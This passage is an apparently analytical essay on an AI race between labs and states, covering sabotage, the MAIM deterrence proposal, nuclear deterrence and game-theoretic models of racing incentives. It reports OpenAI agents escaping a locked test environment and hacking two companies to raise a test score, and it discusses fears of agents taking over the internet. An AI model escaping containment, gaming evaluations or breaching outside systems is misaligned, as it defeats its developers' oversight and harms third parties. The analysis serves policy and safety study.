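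Fear of retaliation is the main limit on such strikes. Mueller notes that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, and that crippling the whole industry would take more than a few small strikes. Saboteurs could cut cables or damage grid connections with less risk of discovery, but attacks small enough to hide would probably do less damage. Companies could also rebuild, or spread training across more sites.

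China claims Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's most advanced chips, and pressure over the island would work by cutting off new chips. In Gan's scenario, a long blockade could delay American AI by more than a year if the United States had no other supply. It would affect a short takeoff much less, because labs could finish on the chips they already had. American chip factories, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building, would also reduce the effect.

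A blockade could easily become a war, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into one. Conversely, if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan for other reasons, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to force concessions. Delaney adds that attacks on American soil would then seem less outlandish.

A nuclear threat might stop a project without an attack. Nuclear strikes are the most destructive option on Delaney's list, which includes explosions high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse from these explosions would damage the power grid and electronics across a wide area, and could set AI back by years. But retaliation could destroy the attacker, so the leading state might reasonably think the threat was a bluff.

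The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same volume as Mueller, compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which states bid by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. A government convinced that it was about to lose its independence might accept a very high risk of nuclear war, while its rival could give up an AI project and still survive.

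### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think these threats could keep the peace. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. Their argument has five steps.

1. One state's attempt to build superintelligence endangers every other state. If it keeps control, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI threatens everyone.
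2. Other states therefore have a strong reason to stop the attempt.
3. They are able to do so, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect.
4. A state that understands this expects its rivals to disable any bid for dominance, so it does not make one.
5. The resulting standoff gives states a reason to accept inspections, since a state that can show its projects are harmless is less likely to suffer an attack.

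The main activity that *Superintelligence Strategy* aims to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade's worth of AI development would take a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' situation, but that governments must work to keep it stable. They want states to agree on the order in which they would escalate, from spying to sabotage to missiles, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to improve their cyber weapons to make missile strikes unnecessary, and to build data centres far from cities. AI inspectors might check a rival's site and report only whether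 it was complying, without revealing its secrets.

MAIM also asks states to leave their data centres vulnerable. The Soviet Union and the United States accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defences because strong defences might tempt one side to strike first. A state that buried its data centres could alarm its rivals in the same way. But leaving data centres vulnerable conflicts with ordinary security advice, since a lab that is easy for a rival government to sabotage is also easier to rob.

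### Whether the threat would work

The critics of MAIM mostly accept that states will not calmly watch a rival build superintelligence, but they doubt that threats of sabotage would produce a stable standoff.

Before a state can respond to a rival, it has to know what the rival is doing. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers might hide data centres or spread training across many sites, and that even an open project may reveal little about how dangerous its AI is. MIRI adds that developers struggle to predict what a new model will do, and that they can make it much more capable after its main training. MIRI also finds the proposal's argument circular, because states are supposed to gain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

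Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that spying can give states enough information at first, and inspections can improve it later. Poor visibility does make any such race dangerous, but that doesn't show that MAIM would work. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had accelerated. A foreign intelligence agency might steal the same data but would have to interpret it without anyone to ask.

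Rivals must also decide what should trigger an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI takes over research gradually, so the leading state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. MIRI also thinks that a recursion, the trigger Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, comes far too late, because it might move too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years. The forecasts of November 2026 are consistent with months, though perhaps only a few.

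Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a good argument for leaving the response vague, but a less convincing one for leaving the trigger vague. Everyone would notice if the power grid failed, whereas two governments could look at the same lab and honestly disagree about whether AI was doing all the research or only most of it.

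MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states could detect these activities more easily, but the rule would also hold back a great deal of harmless AI.

Escalation is the most serious objection. If sabotage only delays a project, a determined state may accept the delay and carry on. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it. It may therefore have little to lose by continuing. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would increase the danger of a wider war.

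The leading state can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project. The leader would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose a less alarming way to develop AI. Gradual attacks would also show that its rivals were serious. They add that MAIM can work even if the victim doesn't know who attacked it, because the fear of sabotage is enough. These last two claims are hard to reconcile, because rivals can't send a warning through an attack that looks like an ordinary fault, and if they make the warning clear, the victim will know whom to punish.

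### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A state that can always retaliate with nuclear weapons is very hard to dominate, whatever AI its rival has. In an interview with Rodriguez in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to take this ability away. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks leaders use to command them, or shoot down the missiles after launch.

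Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely works through seawater, the oceans are vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. To find them, AI might combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and control underwater drones. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American submarines enters service.

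Even very good detection might not be enough. An attacker with an independent 95 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines would have only a 60 percent chance of finding them all. To raise that to 95 percent, it would need a 99.5 percent chance of finding each one. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

Mobile launchers on land are more exposed. Armed forces already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can study, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. But the defender can cover roads with netting, build decoys or move its launchers faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

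Fearon thinks countermeasures like these would defeat even superintelligence. In a disarming strike, thousands of steps must all work on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse them against the real target. Cutting a rival's communications would probably disable its weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. States could also separate their nuclear networks more thoroughly from other computers. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, Russia could keep some in Lake Baikal.

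Fearon thinks perfect missile defence is even less likely. Attackers can add decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether by smuggling in small nuclear devices. Worries about American missile defence have already contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first would not justify panic or a preventive attack.

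Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers, or devise a weapon nobody has imagined. Rendall and colleagues cite the view that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That comparison is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it isn't evidence that any particular weapon is possible. Fearon's argument about countermeasures is stronger because it rests on known limits, such as the fact that no state can fully test a surprise attack.

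The main weakness of relying on countermeasures is that they protect a state only once they are in place. Winter-Levy therefore compares how fast AI creates new threats with how fast other states adapt. If the threats emerge faster, those states are vulnerable until their defences catch up. A fast takeoff makes such periods of vulnerability more likely, but slow bureaucracies can cause them even without a fast takeoff.

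Other states might not notice some windows. They could see a rival fill the ocean with sensors, but might not see that its AI had become much better at interpreting data it already had. The state with the advantage would face delays too, since armed forces need time to test new systems and change their plans. Its leaders would also have to trust the AI enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on its analysis. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think even a 95 percent effective strike would be an enormous gamble.

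Fear of a disarming strike could still cause a war. A nuclear state that thought its weapons would soon be useless might threaten to use them while they still worked. It might also hide weapons abroad or prepare to launch them faster, which would make an accident more likely. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could create new dangers.

### How likely a preventive attack is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that could push states towards preventive war. Rendall and colleagues draw on it when they say it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not work. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might take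 the risk if it saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war over a smaller shift in power than many people expect from superintelligence.

Delaney's estimates look higher, partly because they include cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Delaney sees about a 70 percent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless and, if so, a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through attacks of some kind. Together these imply a 42 percent chance of such attacks. Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down, so the whole sequence has about a 25 percent chance. These are one analyst's judgements, but they suggest that sabotage is much more likely than a successful system of deterrence.

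According to Mueller, the leading state could also try to make an attack less attractive by protecting its AI projects, threatening retaliation, or reassuring rivals or offering them benefits. Protection is expensive, and rivals may read it as preparation for a bid for dominance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends focusing on making the AI industry more resilient and countering new weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats.

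Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than what it can do. According to the newsletter Import AI, a later RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, raises a dilemma. Telling governments how powerful AI could become may make them more willing to attack, but a government that learned this only in the middle of a takeoff would have very little time to try anything milder.

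## How the incentives of civilian labs compare

Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a foreign government that feared superintelligence might attack an American AI project even if a private company owned it. The attacker would care about what the AI could do. But ownership affects how a project behaves, because companies and governments want to come first for different reasons and answer to different people. The frontier labs are already racing each other, so how much danger a race between states would add depends on how governments' incentives compare with the labs'.

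### Five points of difference

| | Frontier labs | States |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | Profit, market share and prestige | Military power, and perhaps a decisive strategic advantage |
| Number of racers | Several in the United States, and more in China | Two main candidates, though others could join |
| Who bears the harm | Everyone, but a lab can lose no more than it is worth | Everyone, but a government answers mainly to its own citizens |
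| What outsiders can see | Products, lawsuits, documents for investors, and what staff reveal | Budgets, and what legislators, journalists and spies find out |
| Who can order a stop | Managers, boards, courts and the government | The government itself, and in a democracy the legislature or courts |

The money at stake can explain much of the civilian labs' haste. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus laid out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But a company can survive coming second, since customers may switch to its next model, whereas a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may not expect another chance to catch up.

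A company also can't lose more than it is worth. If an accident did $14 trillion of damage, a company worth $1.4 trillion could pay for at most a tenth of it. A government has more reason than a company to consider harm to its own citizens, because it is supposed to protect them and may need their votes. It has less reason to consider harm to foreigners, and officials may escape blame for an accident they keep secret.

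Neither kind of project is very open. Anthropic let METR study its research but kept the most informative findings out of the published report. A military project would probably allow even less outside scrutiny. Government involvement has already kept some of the rules for civilian AI secret. In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller labs objected.

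A lab's managers can halt their own work but not a competitor's. Their government could halt every lab on its territory, but racing states have no authority above them that could halt their programs.

### What makes labs careful

Companies have good reasons to fix faults that people can see. Customers leave a lab whose models are unreliable, victims of an accident can sue, and a public failure damages the company's reputation.

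In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. If the same thing had happened in a secret government project, the government could have classified the incident.

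Despite the pause, OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, about six weeks after the disclosure. Basu notes a later New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Publicity made the company more careful only after something had gone wrong, much as NASA became more careful after the Apollo 1 fire.

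Investors can push a lab to move faster. Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he thought public shareholders might make those decisions harder. Staff can push for caution by speaking to journalists, signing open letters or moving to another lab, while scientists in a secret state project can usually object only to their superiors.

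Customers, courts and staff put pressure on a civilian lab that a military project would not face. This pressure would offer little protection against an AI that hid its faults until it was too powerful to stop.

### How much competition speeds up labs

Gan lets the three labs in the takeoff model choose how much of their computing power goes to capability research, with the share for safety research fixed at 5 percent. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all three with nothing. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business, and one lab also wins a prize worth half the industry's total value.

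Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time. The table compares the labs' race with other arrangements, including a common rule that gives every lab the research share that is best for the labs jointly.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
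|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule without a time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 percent risk and the 18 months both come from the same AI Futures Project example, and Gan set the value of a head start so that three labs would choose to race at that pace. The model therefore shows how pace and risk would change if the competition changed, but not how dangerous the real race is. If the racing risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent.

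A lab should accept another month of delay if the month removes enough danger. Gan calls the amount required the lab's hurdle. A hurdle of 1 percent a month means that the delay must cut the cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks, by 0.01. For *N* equal labs,

hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later. κ is how much a month's head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

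The formula comes from comparing what a lab gains and loses by finishing a month sooner. Let *V* be the extra danger from doing so. Each lab counts only the share it bears, *V*/*N*, as a loss. It gains *r* from getting its reward sooner and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* from better odds of winning the prize. The lab stops speeding up when the loss equals the total gain, and multiplying both sides by *N* gives the hurdle.

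With three labs, *r* is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. The hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, made up of three parts:

- **Discounting:** 0.25 percent, because each lab wants its reward sooner.
- **Shared hazard:** 0.50 percent, because each lab ignores two thirds of the danger it creates.
- **Contest:** 7.5 percent, because a faster lab can take the prize from its rivals.

When all labs follow a common rule, discounting is their only remaining reason to hurry. They all finish at the same time, so hurrying cannot change who wins, and they take all of the danger into account. The hurdle is 33 times as high when labs race as it is under the common rule.

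The contest accounts for a little less of the risk than this split suggests. If speed did not affect who won, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If each lab instead counted all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33 percent. The contest and the labs' disregard for danger strengthen each other, because a lab that ignores most of the danger needs only a small reward to hurry. Averaged over the two orders in which they can be removed, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 44 percent if the racing risk is 25 percent instead of 75.

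A takeoff of less than a year, which is quite possible according to the forecasts of November 2026, would encourage labs to race harder. Gan finds that if the racing labs' takeoff would take nine months at a 50 percent research share, and a head start is worth as much as before, they raise the share to its maximum of 95 percent and finish in seven months.

One careful lab cannot do much about this. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, which is only about a quarter of the fall that the common rule would bring. The labs would struggle to make such a rule themselves, since each would gain by breaking it, and an agreement between competitors might raise antitrust concerns. A government could impose the rule on all the labs in its country.

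### The same formula for two states

Gan does not apply the formula to states, and the calculation here does so only as an illustration. In it, two states compete for a winner-take-all prize, so *N* is 2 and π is 1. Gan's other values are unchanged.

| Part of the hurdle, percent a month | Three labs | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting, *r* | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shared hazard, (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 | 0.25 |
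| Contest, κ(*N* − 1)π | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Total | 8.3 | 8.0 |

The two states would race almost as hard as the three labs. They have fewer rivals, which lowers the hurdle, but each has more to lose by coming second, which raises it. Two labs competing for a commercial prize would have a hurdle of only 5.0 percent.

This result assumes that losing to the rival is as bad as a catastrophe. In Gan's model, a catastrophe leaves every racer with nothing, and so does losing when the winner takes the whole prize. This corresponds to an enmity (*e*) of 1 in the 2013 race model. With that model's payoffs, π for two states is *e*/(2 − *e*).

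| Enmity (*e*) | Prize share (π) | Hurdle for two states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 8.0% |

At an enmity of 0.75, the states race exactly as hard as Gan's two labs, because the losing lab keeps a quarter of what the winner has. By this measure, a race between two states is worse than one between two companies only if losing would leave a state with less than a quarter of what it would get by winning. A government might well believe that if it expected its rival to dominate it, but it should not if it expected to remain independent and somewhat poorer.

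The illustration uses a value of κ that Gan fitted to companies, and a month's lead could matter much more in a military contest. Doubling κ would raise the winner-takes-all hurdle to 15.5 percent. Governments may also be more patient than companies, or less patient before an election. The formula assumes that the states start level, know their relative positions, contain no competing labs and never sabotage each other. It also leaves out secret advances, monitoring and the copying of methods, which Gan includes in a separate model of two countries.

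### A single national project

Some of the best arguments for state control are about what a government could do after merging the labs. Without a foreign competitor, a single merged project would have nobody to beat and would bear all the danger it created. Under the formula, its hurdle would be 0.25 percent a month, the same as under the common rule.

A government could also pay for more safety research. The labs in Gan's model use 45 percent of their computing power to serve customers, which a tax-funded project would not have to do. Moving all of that computing power to safety would multiply the safety share by ten, but researchers would learn only about twice as fast because extra safety computing power has diminishing returns in the model. Even so, Gan's results for doubled learning imply that the risk would fall from 75 to about 32 percent without slowing takeoff.

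The same government could instead move the 45 percent to capability research, which would raise the risk to 81 percent. A state project has no customers to satisfy, so it is more able than a civilian lab either to be careful or to race.

States can wait more easily too. A company that pauses must keep paying for its data centres and may lose customers to a rival that carries on. A government can pay the bills out of taxes, as the United States did while NASA rebuilt the Apollo spacecraft. Governments also have resources that companies lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, expertise in biological and nuclear defence, and the ability to coordinate with other countries. These would all help a national project, though a government could also use most of them to supervise private labs.

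A foreign rival removes much of the benefit of merging labs. If the United States combined three labs into one while China ran a similar project, the race between three labs would become a race between two states. In the winner-takes-all illustration, this change lowers the hurdle only from 8.3 to 8.0 percent. Pooling the labs' computing power would also shorten takeoff.

A merger is more beneficial if China is not racing and does not respond to it. But officials in Beijing would probably see an American national project as a crash programme. The American commission that proposed such a project wanted to reach AGI first, so it would be hard to persuade anyone that the project's purpose was caution.

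The number of labs may also matter less than Gan's main results suggest. For those results, Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, Gan's alternative formula gives a hurdle of about 7.5 percent for two labs, not far below the 8.3 percent for three. Closing one of three labs would still remove a source of danger, but the other two would race almost as hard.

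A single project also has one set of managers, who may all make the same mistake. Competing labs can test each other's claims and try different safety methods, and staff who lose an argument at one lab can take their ideas to another. Turchin and Denkenberger include a world of many AIs among their peaceful alternatives, reasoning that none would then have an advantage over the rest. In Gan's results, however, risk rises with the number of labs in every case tested.

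The danger of concentrated power is harder to weigh against other considerations. If a company controlled a superintelligence, the government could still, at first, seize its offices. A government project would have no such authority above it, and the officials in charge might use an obedient AI to escape the limits set by elections and courts. Legislators could demand access and outside inspectors, but a race would give the government a reason to refuse.

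Openness between labs could end the domestic contest without a merger. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real labs publish late and keep some work private, which restores part of the incentive to hurry. Published methods would also reach foreign labs, so a government that thought it was in a race would probably forbid the openness that might slow its own companies.

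On balance, a single project looks safer than competing labs if a government creates it to develop AI slowly and has no close foreign rival. However, a government is most likely to create such a project because it fears a rival, and that motive is also the most likely to make the project hurry.

### Who pushed for speed in 2026

In 2026 the American government bought from, regulated and promoted the same few AI companies, so it was often hard to separate the commercial race from the race between states.

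In its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of AI, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its products for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply chain risk. In mid-July the Air Force ordered major contractors to remove Anthropic products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later the Pentagon told them that they did not have to do so immediately, though it could reverse this decision depending on a court case. This account is from ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026), which relays reporting by the New York Times.

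In this case, the state wanted fewer limits on AI than the lab did. They disagreed more about handing power to AI systems early than about the speed of development, and the order would have slowed the military's adoption of some of the best models. Rivalry with other states was a reason to avoid a complete ban. The National Security Agency kept testing Anthropic's Mythos model for attacking and defending networks, and a former senior official compared stopping that work to "unilateral disarmament".

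Commercial competition weakened Anthropic's position. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist the Pentagon's pressure. A lab that refuses a military contract may only change which company's AI the military uses, unless its competitors also refuse.

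In June the Commerce Department held back models that the labs wanted to sell. It used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, because they thought its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models.

But these limits applied only to release, so labs could keep developing stronger models in the meantime. A state in a race might well want that, since it keeps powerful AI away from foreigners without slowing its own side's research. The government's continued tests of Mythos are consistent with this motive, but also with the simpler explanation that officials were alarmed by a model that was very good at hacking and wanted to understand it. The withdrawal shows that the American government can stop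 a frontier lab from selling a model at short notice, but it is weak evidence that the government would stop a lab from building one.

The strongest public request for a way to slow development came from lab employees. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

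The employees did not speak for their employers, but some employers had already asked for something similar. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that in June OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, a week after Anthropic made a related statement. OpenAI has also argued that no single lab should decide the pace. In Gan's model, labs that race hard against each other would still gain from a rule that bound them all, which is a reason to take these requests seriously. A company can sincerely want the rule and keep racing until it exists. It can also hope that the rule will be easier for large companies to follow than for small ones.

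OpenAI gave up some speed even though no rule required it. In September it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether an AI does what its developers intend. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Earlier that month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

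In this case the lab slowed itself, and the known reasons had nothing to do with the state. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety. But the loss was fairly small, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company might find it much harder to hold back every model for a year while its competitors carried on.

The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and six companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

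In this case the president pushed for speed. He promised that day not to "stifle" AI, and Basu sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Dario Amodei, who had called for a slower pace, signed the accord but called it only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The companies were also moving forward, and on the same day OpenAI presented products meant to let AI act more independently in everyday life.

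The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and puts no limit on how fast labs develop AI, so in Gan's model the racing hurdle stays at 8.3 percent. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would feel safe enough to raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would fall to about 4 percent. The signatories left open the option of making their promises law, but a law with the same contents would still let each lab choose its own speed.

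## Holding a lead or agreeing to slow down

A law that set one speed for every American lab would not bind Chinese labs. A government that wants to develop AI carefully despite a foreign rival can try to get far enough ahead that it could slow down somewhat and still lead, or it can try to agree with the rival that both will slow down.

### The case for a lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that the United States needs a healthy lead over China, partly for safety. A country a year or two ahead when AI begins to automate AI research could spend some months making sure its systems are under control, but one only a month or two ahead would have to choose between safety and keeping its lead. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted labs to guard their secrets much better and to build their largest data centres in the United States.

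Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wants an American lead, but he now wants to slow down as well. He gave two reasons in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

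Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models can teach them a great deal, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Labs give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its competitors.
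2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. They would need government help, since some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with an outline for a law. One provision would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips.

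Amodei's proposed waits would use up some of the American lead if China did not slow down too. One Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about six months behind American models when it came out in October, according to a reply to the LessWrong post *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026). Abu Baker argues that the United States could therefore slow down for a month without much risk, and that at first only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would need to coordinate. That seems right for one month, but two 90-day waits would take about six months, which is the whole lead. The lead might last longer, however.

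### How long a lead would last

A follower learns less from a leader as it catches up, because there is less left to copy. Gan models this with a follower that closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month through diffusion, and also makes some progress of its own. If the leader halts and the follower's own research keeps a steady speed, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*)/δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its catch-up time is longer than its original lag by a factor of

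(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u*

If diffusion supplies four fifths of the follower's progress, *u* is 4 and the factor is about 2. A follower six months behind would then need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, instead of the six it would need with no diffusion.

The 12 months is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. It is less certain than the general point that a lead lasts longer against a rival that mostly copies than against one that mostly does its own research.

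A leader could use its lead in several ways. The next table gives Gan's figures for the risk of catastrophe from either country while the follower races. In the middle column, the danger ends when one country completes its takeoff, perhaps because that country uses its AI to make the other's safe. In the last column, the second country completes its takeoff too.

| What the leader does | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both finish |
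|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Uses 5% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Does its research with a model from some months earlier | 87% | 97% |

These percentages assume the same 75 percent risk as Gan's model of three labs, so the differences between the rows are more useful than the percentages themselves. A pause at the start of takeoff helps a great deal in the middle column. A risk ceiling is worse than racing because it causes most of its delay near the end, when both countries have very dangerous systems and the follower, which takes less care, has time to catch up.

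Using an older model for research is similar to the wait that Amodei proposes, and it also raises the total risk if the rival keeps racing. The effect would depend on the length of the wait, but this risk is a good reason to worry about a purely American speed limit that takes effect mostly in the last months of takeoff.

### What the winner would do next

The essayist Gwern Branwen has asked what a country should do after it wins a race to AGI. A rival a few months behind will soon have AGI too, unless the winner stops it. The answer makes a large difference in Gan's last column, where the risk after a year-long pause by the leader is 29 percent if the leader's victory ends the danger and 94 percent if the rival carries on.

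A winner could offer its safety methods to the rival. In Gan's model, if both countries finish and the follower's own safety research is half as productive as the leader's, adopting half of the leader's safety progress lowers the risk after the leader's pause from 94 to 47 percent. The winner could also use force, but the rival might attack first if it expected that.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, and how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when industry, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these factors, it would be hard to assume that the United States still controlled it. Katzke and Futerman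 make a similar argument about superintelligence.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that racing would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear war, and make safety research less effective. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and think that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, could bring most of the benefits at much lower risk. Their objections are strong against racing for its own sake but weaker against Amodei's plan, in which the leader uses its lead to slow down. That plan still needs some account of what happens when the lead runs out.

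Kreps suggests that a faster race might be more stable because states would spend less time guessing about each other, but speed would shorten the guessing only if one state's victory settled the contest. If the loser kept its own programme, both states would go on guessing, with more powerful AI.

### Making the lead longer

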